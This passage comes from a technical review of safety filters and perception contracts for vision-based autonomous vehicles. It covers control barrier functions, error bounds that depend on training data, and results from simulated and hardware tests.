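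1. A network verification tool called CROWN calculates the lowest and highest estimates that the network could produce from any image within the pixel limit of the received one. The unaltered image is among these, so the range includes the estimate it would have given.
2. The filter widens this range by a base error, the network's largest error on unaltered images. The verification tool can't supply this number. The designers have to assume it or obtain it from a separate calibration.
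3. For the proposed command, the filter finds the lowest V that could result one step later, over all states in the widened range and all permitted disturbances. If it is zero or positive, the command passes.
4. Otherwise, the filter applies the command for which this lowest value is as high as possible.

The safety proof assumes that the system has one input and that, near the edge of the region where V ≥ 0, the same direction of that input is safe for every possible state. For the aircraft near the left edge of the runway, the safe direction is to the right. Some command keeps the true state safe, and the filter's command goes at least as far in the same direction, so it also keeps the true state safe. This reasoning holds even if no command brings the lowest V up to zero, because the states that keep it below zero may already lie outside the safe region, where the true state cannot be.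 Engineers can check before deployment that a common direction exists near the edge. The system has to check as it runs whether the range of possible states is small enough for this to apply.

In the taxiing test, the attack changed each pixel by up to 0.021, in images with an average pixel value of 0.5. This was enough to steer an unprotected aircraft off the runway, but an aircraft with GUARDIAN stayed on. Between 233 and 236 m down the runway, the range of possible positions extended past the 10 m edge, and the filter ordered a full right turn of 12 degrees. The researchers then simulated 100,000 other trajectories that began at random points in the initial range, and all of them stayed on the runway. This is weaker evidence than 100,000 separate attacked runs would be, because all the trajectories used the ranges from one attacked run, and any trajectory that strayed outside the range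 was moved back into it.

GUARDIAN can tolerate very large errors when the same input direction is safe for every possible state. In another test, a system whose input sets its velocity has to stay between −1 and 1. The guarantee holds unless the range of possible states extends past both −0.99 and 0.99. Errors of almost 0.99 in either direction are therefore acceptable, because the range is too narrow to extend past both points. In the same example, MR-CBF filters ran out of valid inputs when the sensor noise doubled.

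Each step took about 0.03 seconds for the aircraft. Calculating V offline is the larger obstacle, because the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

### Checking the drift everywhere and the input only at the estimate

An obstacle straight ahead violates GUARDIAN's main assumption, because different possible positions call for different directions. For this case, Rober and colleagues designed the filter mentioned earlier, which searches for the lowest D but evaluates L_g h only at the estimate. They call it a *drift-measurement-robust CBF* (DMR-CBF), and its condition is

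(lowest D(s) over all s in X) + L_g h(x̂)u ≥ 0

If the estimate is slightly right of centre, the filter steers right, even though the robot may actually be slightly left of centre. This lets the filter pick a direction, but the general guarantee no longer holds.

Only one thing can go wrong. If u meets the DMR-CBF condition, then at the true state x

D(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ [L_g h(x) − L_g h(x̂)]u

The barrier condition can fail only if the right-hand side is negative, which means the input is less helpful at the true state than at the estimate. Once the filter has chosen an input, it can calculate the worst value of this difference over X. If the input satisfies the DMR-CBF condition by at least that much, it is safe at every possible state.

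This after-the-fact certificate takes little computation, but it is likely to fail when the robot faces an obstacle that could be on either side. The filter then has no proof that its command is safe and no better command to switch to. Rober and colleagues report collision rates but not how often the certificate held.

The DMR-CBF also treats D and L_g h separately, so it can reject safe inputs. In the scalar example with the estimate at 1, the lowest D is −0.10 and L_g h at the estimate is zero, so no input meets the condition, even though an input of 2 is safe. Leaving out the states above 1 would fix the problem in this example.

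The *neural measurement-robust CBF* (NMR-CBF) replaces the search for the lowest D with a small neural network, which takes the estimate and the error bound and outputs how much to tighten the condition. The network first learns to reproduce the DMR-CBF's values. It is then trained further in simulated runs, with penalties for leaving the safe set, changing the proposed commands and tightening the condition more than necessary. The NMR-CBF is faster and less cautious than the DMR-CBF, but it has no safety guarantee, because the network can tighten the condition too little, especially in situations unlike those in its training.

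### How the filters compare

Rober and colleagues compared the filters in 1,000 simulated runs per setting. In the first task, a point robot had to reach a goal directly behind an obstacle with a radius of 0.25 m. The position error ranged from zero to 0.5 m per coordinate, twice the obstacle's radius. The DMR-CBF and NMR-CBF had no collisions at any error level. With the duality filter, the robot was slow to get around the obstacle and sometimes ran out of time. With GUARDIAN, which was used outside its assumptions, the robot often failed to commit to one side of the obstacle and also had collisions.

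The second task used a quadrotor with 12 state variables, which also had to respect limits on tilt and altitude. GUARDIAN's grid could not handle that many variables. At an error level of 0.3, the results were:

| Filter | Unsafe runs | Timeouts | Average time to goal | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBF | 17.7% | 0% | 4.50 s | 0.47 ms |
| R-CBF, both coefficients 0.2 | 15.5% | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.51 ms |
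| R-CBF, both coefficients 1 | 3.8% | 0% | 4.54 s | 0.59 ms |
| Adaptive R-CBF | 15.7% | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.54 ms |
| Duality filter | 0% | 2.0% | 4.68 s | 45.28 ms |
| DMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 4.58 s | 2.27 ms |
| NMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 4.56 s | 0.57 ms |

The adaptive R-CBF was hardly safer than the standard filter. This fits its theory, which at large errors guarantees only that the system stays within an inflated safe set. At an error level of 0.1, all the robust filters were safe, so the choice between them matters mainly when perception is poor.

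The duality filter's main disadvantage on the quadrotor was computing time. It took 45 ms per step, 20 times as long as the DMR-CBF, which limits it to about 22 command updates a second. The quadrotor reached the goal only about 0.1 seconds later with the duality filter than with the DMR-CBF.

Zero failures in 1,000 runs are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The simulated errors were random and constant within each run, so these rates are weak evidence of how the controllers would handle an error chosen to do the most harm. The NMR-CBF also had an advantage because it was trained on constant errors of the same kind.

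The quadruped test from the first section gives some hardware evidence that the NMR-CBF is safer than the standard filter. The NMR-CBF kept the Go2 safe in all ten of its runs, while the standard filter failed in three of ten. If the two filters were equally safe, all three failures would fall on the standard filter by chance about one time in ten. The recorded paths make chance a less likely explanation. In one failed run, the robot and its estimated position were on opposite sides of the first obstacle, so the standard filter corrected too little. The researchers had set the NMR-CBF's error bound to cover both the offset they had added and the drift they had seen in earlier tests. A robot in an unfamiliar place would need another way to set that bound.

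## Turning a tolerance into a requirement on training data

The methods described so far mostly take the error bound as given, but a trained network is often accurate only near its training data. A network trained on one stretch of road may locate a car well there and badly a few metres to the side. The safety argument then becomes circular, because the controller keeps the car near familiar states only if perception is accurate, which it is only near those states. An error bound that held uniformly across states would avoid this circularity.

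Dean, Matni and colleagues resolved this circular dependence for linear systems by writing each direction of it as an inequality and working out when both inequalities can hold at once. Later work used the same reasoning to derive rules for how many images to collect and where to collect them.

### How the two bounds close on each other

Suppose each training image is stored with the true state in which the camera took it. Let R be the largest error on the training images. Assume that within a distance r of any training state, the error changes by at most S per unit of distance. At a distance D from the nearest training state, the perception error E then satisfies

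E ≤ R + S·D

An error function with this property is called *slope-bounded*. This is weaker than having a Lipschitz constant of S, because it compares each state only with a training state, not with every nearby state.

The controller supplies the other inequality. Let G be its error gain, and let D₀ be the system's largest distance from the training states under perfect perception. Then

D ≤ D₀ + G·E

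Substituting the first inequality into this one and solving for D gives

D ≤ (D₀ + G·R) / (1 − S·G)

provided that S·G is below 1. The slope bound only holds up to the distance r, so the right-hand side must be at most r. Rearranged, that is the condition in the paper's main theorem:

G ≤ (1 − D₀/r) / (S + R/r)

If it holds, the system never strays further than r from the training data, and the perception error never exceeds (R + S·D₀)/(1 − S·G). (The formula printed in the paper lacks the factor S in front of D₀, but the steps of the proof produce it.)

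The argument is no longer circular because the state at each step depends only on errors made at earlier steps. If the car has stayed within the distance so far, those errors were small enough to keep it there at the next step too. The car therefore stays within the distance at every step, provided it starts close enough to the data.

For example, with a training error of 0.05 m, a slope of 0.2, a radius of 1 m and a D₀ of 0.1 m, the condition allows an error gain of up to 3.6. With a gain of 3, the car stays within 0.625 m of the training data and the error stays below 0.175 m, which is 3.5 times the training error. With a gain of 4, the formula gives a distance of 1.5 m, which is outside the region where the slope bound holds, so the guarantee is lost. With a gain of 5, S·G reaches 1, so each error can move the car far enough to cause another error of the same size, and the formula gives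 no bound.

Engineers can meet the condition by improving the network, choosing a less sensitive controller or planning routes closer to the training data. For a vehicle that follows waypoints, D₀ is at most the distance from the route to the training data plus the largest tracking deviation that jumps between waypoints cause. Dean, Matni and colleagues add the condition as a constraint when they search for a controller.

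The slope S must also be estimated from data. The researchers propose drawing more samples around each training state, taking the steepest slope they find, and adding a margin for steeper slopes between the samples. Computing the margin requires a Lipschitz constant for the error function, which is usually unknown. The method also needs many samples. They estimate that covering a neighbourhood in d dimensions at a spacing of r/10 takes 10^d samples, or 10,000 around every training state if d is 4.

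### Why the condition cannot be relaxed in general

Multiplying two worst cases often gives a condition that is stricter than necessary, so Dean, Matni and colleagues looked for systems in which the condition is exact. When the task is to hold the system at a point where the network makes no error, the condition reduces to G < 1/S. They proved that for a certain class of systems, some error function with slope S makes the system unstable once G reaches 1/S.

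The system dx/dt = ax + u from the section on linear controllers shows the same thing. With the command −k times the estimate, its error gain is k/(k − a). Let the network understate the state by a fraction S, so that the estimate is (1 − S)x. The feedback constant is then in effect k(1 − S), and it must exceed a to bring the state back. This requires

S < 1 − a/k = 1/G

With a = 1 and k = 2, the system remains stable if the network understates the state by 40%, but not if it understates it by 50%. Overstating the state by 50% would be harmless here because it only strengthens the feedback. The condition is therefore exact for the worst error function with a given slope, but a particular network may violate it and still keep the system stable.

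### Tests with simulated images

Dean, Matni and colleagues tested the theory with two kinds of images. One set showed a blurry white circle on a black background, at 64 by 64 pixels. The other came from a dashboard camera in the driving simulator CARLA, at 800 by 600 pixels. In both cases the moving object had to follow a repeating path and had simple dynamics, with independent acceleration commands along the two axes.

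They estimated the circle's position with a linear function of the pixels. For the driving images they tried both a small convolutional network, trained on about 30,000 images from around the path, and visual odometry, which matches features in a new image with those in one of about 200 stored images whose positions are known.

For each method, they ran controllers with and without the robustness condition 200 times. The controllers without it were an LQG controller and one that minimises the worst deviation but does not account for how errors grow farther from the training data. Both drove the system away from the training data until perception failed. The controllers designed with the condition kept the system within a bounded neighbourhood of the data.

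The comparison supports the explanation of why the ordinary controllers fail. It is weaker evidence for the guarantee, because the plots show medians and quartiles of the tracking error while the theorem bounds the worst-case error. Visual odometry also may not satisfy the slope assumption, because its estimate can jump when feature matching fails. The researchers saw no such failures with the robust controllers.

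### How many samples a tolerance requires

The slope argument starts from a network that already exists. Before training one, an engineer would rather know how much data to collect. Dean, Taylor and colleagues answer this for a simple error model. Let n(x) be the number of training samples whose states lie within a distance γ of x. The model assumes that the error at x is at most

Lγ + σ/√n(x)

The term Lγ arises because the samples come from nearby states and not from x itself. The other term comes from noise in the recorded states, and it shrinks as more samples average it out. For the error to stay below the tolerance at x, the number of samples must satisfy

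n(x) > σ² / (tolerance − Lγ)²

With σ = 1 and Lγ = 0.1, a tolerance of 0.2 requires more than 100 samples in the neighbourhood, and a tolerance of 0.12 requires more than 2,500. At 0.1 or below, no number of samples is enough, because averaging doesn't remove the error from using neighbouring states. The engineer would have to choose a smaller γ, which leaves fewer samples in each neighbourhood.

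Data should therefore be densest where the tolerance is smallest. In the scalar example from the section on measurement-robust barrier functions, the tolerance was about 0.106 near x = 0.55 and 0.018 at the edges of the safe set. With σ = 0.1 and Lγ = 0.01, two samples per neighbourhood are enough near x = 0.55, while the edges need about 150. If the whole interval were sampled at the density required at the edges, most of the samples would be unnecessary. Dean, Taylor and colleagues recommend non-uniform sampling for this reason, although they used a regular grid for their simulated Segway.

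In that example, the states that need the most data are also the most dangerous to visit. Collecting images there requires another way to estimate the state, such as a noisy but dependable second sensor.

The error model comes from Nadaraya–Watson regression, which estimates the state for a new image by averaging the recorded states of the training images that resemble it. Dean, Taylor and colleagues derive a bound of the required form for this method, but it holds with high probability only at a single fixed state, not uniformly over all states. The constant σ is also larger than the noise in the recorded states, because it includes factors for the number of dimensions and the desired probability.

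### What each improvement in accuracy costs

Under the density rule, the need for data grows quickly as the tolerance shrinks. If samples are spread evenly over p dimensions, the number in a neighbourhood is proportional to γ^p. The total number of samples needed is then smallest when Lγ is p/(p + 2) of the tolerance, and it grows in proportion to (1/tolerance)^(p+2). Halving the tolerance therefore requires 16 times as much data for p = 2 and 256 times as much for p = 6.

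Dean and Recht prove a result that covers all states in a region at once. During training, a noisy second sensor steers the system to random positions spread evenly over the region and supplies the recorded states. A linear controller then uses the learned estimates as if they were exact. Its cost is the largest weighted tracking deviation or input, and its excess cost is the amount by which this can exceed the cost under perfect perception. Apart from a logarithmic factor, their bound on the excess cost shrinks in proportion to

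(1/T)^(1/(p+4))

for T samples and p measured dimensions. Halving the bound takes 64 times as much data for p = 2 and 1,024 times as much for p = 6.

These figures are higher than those from the density rule because the proof guarantees only about half the square root of the number of samples one would expect in each neighbourhood. The number of samples actually needed may therefore grow more slowly than the theorem implies, but it still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

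The theorem also applies only to very large data sets. It requires more than 100 million samples for p = 2, an error gain of 1, noise of at most 0.1 in the recorded positions and a failure probability of 1%, even with the most favourable smoothness constants possible. Dean and Recht used 2,000 samples in their experiments, so the theorem is more useful for comparing tasks than for deciding how many images to collect.

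In one experiment, a simulated drone with a downward-facing camera collected training images while flying circles with radii of 35 to 45 m. It could then follow an oval path that stayed at least 38 m from the centre. On a path that came within 32 m of the centre, the errors grew until the drone left the region covered by the training data and became unstable. It briefly regained an accurate estimate but did not recover.

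A simulated car failed even on a path inside the sampled region. Its training data also came from driving in circles, so they covered the positions well but included few headings at each one. A dashboard camera's image depends on heading as well as position, so p is 3 for this task. A SLAM system, which adds new images to its map as the car drives, completed the same path.

### Planning routes inside the trained region

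A planner can also avoid the problem by rejecting routes where perception might fail. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2022), in *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules*, do this for nonlinear systems with deep networks. Their network estimates only what a single image can show, such as position and heading, and an observer estimates the rest, such as speed.

The method relies on *contraction theory*, which studies systems whose trajectories converge towards each other. Let d_c be the distance between the planned and the true state, and d_e the distance between the true and the estimated state. Without disturbances, a contracting controller shrinks d_c at a rate of at least λ_c, and a contracting observer shrinks d_e at a rate of at least λ_e. With perception errors of up to E and bounded disturbances w₁ and w₂, the distances change at rates that satisfy

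d_c′ ≤ −λ_c·d_c + L·d_e + w₁

d_e′ ≤ −λ_e·d_e + b·E + w₂

The constant L limits how much harm a wrong estimate does to the control command, and b is how strongly the observer reacts to the network's output. Integrating the inequalities along a plan gives a *tube*, a region around the plan that the true state cannot leave. For the simulated car in the paper, λ_c was 2.5 and L was 3.28. A lasting estimation distance could therefore keep the car up to 1.3 times that distance from its plan. (The two distances weight the components of the state differently, so neither is in metres.)

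Chou and colleagues offer three ways to bound E:

- a single bound for the whole trained region, which is simple but too high if the network has a few spikes of error;
- the error at a training state plus a slope times the distance to it, which is tight for narrow tubes but grows as the tube widens;
- the largest training error inside the tube plus a fixed allowance for gaps between samples, which suits wide tubes.

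With the slope-based bound, E depends on d_c, so the circularity returns. If the slope adds a term s·d_c to the second inequality, the tube stays bounded indefinitely only if L·s < λ_c·λ_e. This condition plays the same role as the requirement S·G < 1. For a plan of limited length, the tube only has to stay narrow enough until the plan ends.

The planner builds a route from short random manoeuvres. It accepts a manoeuvre only if the whole tube avoids obstacles and stays where the network was trained and where the controller and observer are known to work. Chou and colleagues compared it with a planner that ignored the limits of these regions and with one that assumed perfect state estimates. The last three columns show how many runs left the tube that the planner had predicted:

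| Simulated task | Training images | Runs | Full method | Ignoring the trained region | Assuming perfect estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car among obstacles | 250,000 | 150 | 0 | 90 | 60 |
| Quadrotor among obstacles | 140,000 | 150 | 0 | 61 | 142 |

Some runs with the simpler planners ended in crashes. In the examples the paper describes, the plan had left the training range and the network's error had risen sharply.

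In a third task, a robot arm held a rubber duck at an unknown orientation and had to determine each of its three angles to within 0.1 radians from camera images. The full method succeeded in all 100 trials because it moved the arm to positions where the network was more accurate. Ignoring the trained region reduced the number of successes to 79, and keeping the arm still reduced it to 7. In one failure, the arm moved so close to the camera that the duck left the picture.

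The tubes are only as reliable as the constants used to compute them. Chou and colleagues estimate these constants with extreme value theory, which extrapolates from the largest values in a sample to the largest value possible. Each estimate is at least as large as the true value with a chosen probability, but this is guaranteed only in the limit of infinitely many samples. The training images were free of noise, and the car's network received the obstacle positions as an input. All of the tests were run in simulation, where it is easy to produce a quarter of a million labelled images.

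### Data rules for deep networks

Dean and Recht showed how much training data is enough to bring the worst error of kernel methods, such as Nadaraya–Watson regression, below a given tolerance. Little work from 2025 and 2026 does the same for deep networks. Most work from those years instead measures the error of a network that has already been trained.

*VISION-SLS* (2026) is the closest successor to the 2019 work. It also designs the controller through the system's responses to errors, but it takes its estimates from a deep network and can use an error bound that varies with the state. It checks the bound on samples that were not used to fit it. In one experiment, a network trained on 1,096 images in varying light had a fixed error bound of 0.05, which covered 99.8% of the errors along the robot's path. The data set is small by the standards of the kernel theorems, but those theorems guarantee,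 with high probability, that no error in the region exceeds the bound. In this experiment, 0.2% of the errors along the path exceeded it.

*ATOM-CBF* (2025) deals with deep networks whose inputs differ from their training data. It adapts the safety filter to such inputs.

*Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) keeps the idea that error grows with distance from the data. It defines the error bound at a new input as the largest gap between the network's output and that of any plausible true function that fits the training data. This avoids assuming a slope for the network's error, but the engineer has to specify which functions are plausible. For a camera, that means knowing how the position can vary between similar images, which is about as hard to establish as the slope.

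Kernel methods have continued to improve. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) tests a new bound on a control task with up to 1,000 data points and a permitted failure probability of 0.1%. The controller succeeded least often with an older bound by Abbasi-Yadkori, so the choice of bound affects what a controller can achieve with the same data. But the unknown function in that task is part of the system's behaviour rather than a map from images to states.

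Other researchers drop the smoothness assumptions and accept a bound that holds with a stated probability. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, let the bound vary with the state and chose its values to make the safety proof as tight as possible. On a simulated car that must climb a hill, their bounds gave tighter guarantees than earlier time-varying bounds. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) combines state-dependent bounds with a calculation of all the states the complete system can reach.

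## Perception contracts: tolerances that vary with state and environment

The accuracy of a perception network varies with place and weather, and the accuracy that most controllers need varies with place. A *perception contract* accounts for both. For each true state x, it gives a set M(x) of estimates that the perception module may output. The set can be wide at one state and narrow at another, and engineers can write separate contracts for clear weather and for fog.

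A contract has to meet two conditions:

- *Conformance*: at every state in the region of interest and in every permitted environment, the module's actual output lies in M(x).
- *Correctness*: the closed loop stays safe if the controller receives any estimates from M(x), including the worst one at every step.

Together they guarantee safety by the assume-guarantee reasoning of the first section. The simplest contract is a tolerance of ε, where M(x) contains every estimate within ε of x. In most of the studies below, researchers proved correctness for a model of the system but only tested conformance on samples.

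### Large errors that do no harm

The robot in front of the wall shows how much a single number can exclude. With its stopping line at 0.5 m and a speed constant of 1 per second, its tolerance was 0.5 m. Suppose it also receives a new estimate every 0.1 seconds and cannot drive faster than 2 m/s. From 0.2 m or more away, it cannot reach the wall before the next estimate arrives, so every estimate is acceptable there. At a smaller distance d, the robot avoids driving into the wall in the next step as long as

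d̂ ≤ 0.5 + 10d

At 0.1 m from the wall, the contract permits estimates up to 1.5 m, and at the wall it permits estimates up to 0.5 m. A network whose error can reach 0.1 m plus 10% of the distance breaks the uniform limit of 0.5 m beyond 4 m, but it conforms to this contract everywhere. (This robot can stop instantly. A real one needs room to brake, which narrows the contract.)

A contract can also permit errors that cancel each other. The taxiing aircraft described earlier sets its steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ, where p is the estimated offset in metres and θ the estimated heading error in degrees. If the network overstates p by 1 m and understates θ by 1.7 degrees, the steering angle stays almost the same. A set M(x) stretched in that direction can include this pair of errors while excluding errors of the same size that have matching signs.

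### Sets sized by the safety proof

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, built sets of this kind for a lane-keeping car and a robot that drives between rows of corn. They centred each state's set on the network's typical output for that state, which they found by regression on simulated images, so the centre already includes any systematic bias. They then used tools that analyse the controller's program code to make each set as large as possible without losing safety.

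This order ensures correctness by construction. It doesn't establish how often the real network stays inside the sets, which Hsieh and colleagues measured on simulated images. The match was over 90% in some conditions but poor in parts of the state space. They attribute the poor matches to their strict safety requirement, which had to hold after every step. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) later generated contracts automatically for the same two kinds of vehicle and found that the contracts also fitted test images recorded while the systems were running.

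### Landing an aircraft by camera

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, instead fitted the sets to data from the perception module first and then tried to prove safety. Their simulated aircraft approaches a runway at 10 m/s, starting 2.3 km away and 120 m above the ground. A neural network finds certain points of the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation estimates the aircraft's position and orientation from them. The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the touchdown point, or abort the landing.

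The study varied the strength of the ambient light and the angle of the sun. To build a contract, the researchers drew random states and lighting conditions and recorded the module's estimate for each. They computed the centre of M(x) with ordinary regression and its radius with quantile regression, which fits a curve that a chosen share of the data stays below.

The share of estimates inside the contract is its measured conformance. To be confident, except with probability δ, that the true conformance is at most g lower than the measured one, they needed

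n = ln(1/δ) / (2g²)

samples. For δ = 0.1% and g = 1%, this is about 34,500, and they used 40,000. Their target was a true conformance of 90%, so the measured value had to be at least 91%.

The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a contract that does not depend on the samples. Li and colleagues fitted the contract to the same samples they used to measure its conformance, so the calculation does not strictly guarantee 90%. Stronger evidence comes from a test on new data, in which 98.6% of about 30,000 estimates from 30 simulated landings were inside the contract.

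With a contract in hand, an algorithm named DaRePC calculates every position the aircraft could reach if all its estimates came from the contract. There are three possible results:

- The aircraft always stays inside the boxes, so the contract is correct.
- At some moment every reachable position is outside the boxes, so the algorithm reports the starting states and lighting conditions as a counterexample.
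- Some reachable positions are outside. The algorithm then splits the starting states into two groups, removes lighting conditions in which the estimates were far from the truth, fits a new contract to the remaining conditions and tries again.

The algorithm always keeps one nominal lighting condition in which a safe landing is known to be possible. Li and colleagues prove that the algorithm terminates if two assumptions hold. The contract must shrink to the module's exact output as the conditions narrow to the nominal one, and the system must pass or fail the requirement by some positive margin. They tested the shrinking on 80,000 samples, and after three and six rounds of removing conditions, each new contract lay inside the previous one.

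For starting altitudes between 118 and 122 m, the algorithm found a correct contract after 12 rounds, with a measured conformance of 92.4%. It had removed most conditions with very weak or very strong ambient light, as well as a region with nearly normal ambient light and the sun at about 14 to 23 degrees, where glare hid the runway points. At the same sun angles, it kept some conditions with weak ambient light because the sun made up for the missing brightness. Testing ambient light and sun angle separately could have missed both results.

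The algorithm reported a counterexample for starting altitudes between 100 and 140 m. The aircraft violated the requirement in all 30 simulations that used starting states and lighting drawn from that counterexample.

The same study applied the method to a simulated racing drone that flies through gates in varying fog and light. Its perception module was more sensitive to these conditions, so the researchers lowered the target conformance to 70%.

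| | Landing aircraft | Racing drone |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance on the samples used for fitting | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance along simulated runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe runs in the approved conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe runs in the removed conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The simulations support the choice of conditions, but the safety proof covers few of the runs. The proof assumes that every estimate is within the contract, and about 410 of the aircraft's estimates were outside it, an average of 14 per landing. All 30 landings were still safe, and only one left the region the algorithm calculated. This is probably because the aircraft moves only a short distance between images, so bad estimates do little harm unless many occur in a row.

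The drone's perception module combines the current image with earlier ones, so its error depends on the path flown as well as on the current state. The researchers therefore sampled along the planned path, and the resulting contract may not hold on other paths.

All these percentages also depend on how the researchers drew the samples. If lighting or approach paths differ in service, conformance can fall without any change to the network. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a step in which engineers check the guarantee against data from the new setting. In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) extend contracts from guaranteeing that a system stays in a safe set to guaranteeing stability, meaning that it also settles into its intended motion. Using images from a simulator and Google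 Earth, they apply these contracts to find the conditions in which an automated landing system works.

### Fog in a drone swarm

A contract must be wide enough to cover the perception errors that occur, yet narrow enough for the safety proof to hold, and sometimes no contract meets both requirements. *Assuring Safety of Vision-Based Swarm Formation Control* (Hsieh, Koh and colleagues, 2022) reports such a case for a simulated chain of drones. Each drone compares the image from its downward camera with the image from the drone ahead, and calculates their relative position from at least eight ground features that appear in both. As two drones move apart, their images overlap less and the error grows, so a single worst-case error bound would be far too pessimistic for drones that are close together.

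The researchers chose a controller that fits this pattern. It rounds every distance to the nearest value in a list in which each value is a times the one before. If the estimate rounds to the true distance, the error has no effect at all. For a true distance r on the list, the contract is therefore

r/√a ≤ r̂ < r·√a

With a = 1.2, the distance estimate can be about 9% too low or 10% too high. That is an error of roughly 0.2 m at 2 m and 2 m at 20 m. A similar rule applies to the direction from one drone to the next.

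The safety theorem guarantees that the distance between neighbouring drones stays between a minimum and a maximum, but only if the values in the list are close enough together. Suppose the limits are 2 m and 20 m, and every pair of neighbours should keep the same distance. The list has 11 values strictly between the rounded limits when a = 1.2, but none when a = 10, in which case the theorem does not apply to any starting formation.

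Hsieh and colleagues sampled 10,000 relative positions between 2 and 20 m and chose *a* so that the contract covered 99% of the cameras' estimates. They repeated the calculation for 90%. Both values of *a* grew faster than exponentially as the fog thickened over five levels. In the heaviest fog, *a* was too large for the safety theorem to apply.

The drones might still be safe in that fog. Lowering the coverage from 99% to 90% gives a smaller a, which makes the theorem easier to satisfy, but then one estimate in ten is outside the contract. The theorem also uses a simplified model in which the drones take their images at the same moment, exchange them without delay and move exactly to distances on the list.

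### Deriving the condition from the controller alone

The landing and swarm studies both needed data from the perception module to choose their sets. Păsăreanu and colleagues instead compute the weakest assumption, the diagram of permitted output sequences mentioned in the first section, from the controller and the airplane alone.

Their taxiing airplane must stay within 8 m of the centre line and within 35 degrees of its direction. The simplest model divides the offset into three bands (left, centre and right) and the heading into three more, so the network has nine possible outputs. The controller can go straight, turn left or turn right. After checking that this model is safe with perfect perception, the algorithm proceeds in four steps:

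1. It lets the network output anything, and marks every state that violates a safety limit as an error.
2. It also marks the states from which the airplane reaches an error before the network's next output, since no output can prevent that.
3. It groups the states that the same sequence of outputs could lead to. If any state in a group is an error, the whole group counts as an error.
4. It deletes the errors. The remaining sequences of outputs are the permitted ones.

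Three of the nine outputs make the controller steer straight. An airplane that starts in the centre band and points straight ahead stays safe if the network produces only these three outputs, even if they are wrong. If an output makes the airplane turn right from there, the next output must make it turn left, because in this coarse model the airplane is already in the right-hand band and heading outwards.

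Finer models take longer to analyse, but the assumption stays small:

| Possible network outputs | States in the model of controller and airplane | States in the assumption | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 93 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.4 s |
| 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 s |

A second version of the algorithm also uses the true state and lists the acceptable outputs for each state. These lists form a perception contract. For example, if the airplane is between 2.7 and 8 m to the right of the centre line and points at least 12 degrees to the right, it must turn left. Three of the nine outputs cause a left turn, and all three are acceptable. One of them places the airplane in the centre band, so an offset error of several metres is harmless in this state as long as the heading estimate is in the correct band. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest training networks against such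 lists, so that training does not penalise errors the controller can tolerate.

The algorithm proves correctness by searching the whole model, so the proof applies to a real airplane only as far as the model's bands and steps describe its motion. Instead of relying on the network to conform, a program compares its outputs with the permitted sequences and stops the system at the first violation. This monitor works without the true state, but is stricter as a result. For some systems, no condition on the outputs alone is enough for safety.

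To estimate how often the monitor would intervene, the researchers measured the network's error rates on 11,108 images. In the resulting model, the network classified an airplane in the left band as being in the centre band 68% of the time. The probability that the monitor stops the airplane at least once approaches 1 as the taxiing time grows, although it rises much more slowly for a more accurate network. The approach therefore interrupts taxiing to keep the airplane safe, and it guarantees safety only if the airplane can stop safely whenever the monitor intervenes. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, by Watson, Alur and colleagues, continues this work with a probabilistic method for environments that change.

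### Inverse contracts and a quadcopter landing

A contract starts from the true state, which the controller doesn't have during operation. An *inverse perception contract* starts from the estimate and gives a set of states that should contain the true one, so the controller can adapt to the uncertainty of each measurement.

*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) tested the idea on a real quadcopter. A motion-capture system measured the quadcopter's own position, and an onboard camera located a landing pad by a printed marker. The camera's images lagged slightly behind the motion-capture data, so the pad's estimated position was wrong when the quadcopter was moving. The quadcopter had to switch off its motors inside a 10 by 10 by 5 cm box above the pad.

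The researchers trained a small neural network on 5,000 measurements. Given the quadcopter's state and an estimate of the pad's position, the network outputs an ellipsoid meant to contain the pad's true position. They penalised ellipsoids that missed the true position and ellipsoids that were larger than necessary. Without the penalty on size, the network could have learned to avoid misses by outputting very large ellipsoids.

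If the ellipsoid fits inside the target box, the quadcopter flies to a point above its centre and switches off the motors to land. If not, it flies to the near side of the ellipsoid and measures again. In ten landings with the pad in different places, the quadcopter succeeded every time. A version that always acted on its first estimate failed nine times out of ten.

Sun and colleagues prove that the quadcopter switches off in the right place if the ellipsoid contains the pad. The evidence for this containment, the conformance condition, comes from measurements. In a flight test, the ellipsoid missed the true position in 0.19% of cases. The paper also derives a statistical bound on this rate, but one of its terms grows with the square root of the ratio of network parameters to samples. The network has roughly 11,000 parameters, about twice the number of samples, so the bound is probably too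 loose to be useful here.

The measured rate is an average over all measurements, but the quadcopter acts only on those with small ellipsoids, which may be wrong more or less often than the rest. The rate also depends on the camera delay. When the researchers increased the number of images waiting in the camera's buffer from one to five, the ellipsoid missed the true position 11.05% of the time. The landing procedure may also never finish, because a new measurement isn't necessarily more accurate than the last.

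### Training a controller for known errors

If perception is too inaccurate for an existing controller, engineers can look for one that tolerates the measured errors. In *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022) trained a controller together with a barrier function for this purpose. They first fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts both a value and its uncertainty, to pairs of estimated and true states. For each new estimate, the model gives an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with 95% probability. The controller acts on the centre of the ellipsoid, and training penalises any state in the ellipsoid at which the resulting command violates the barrier condition.

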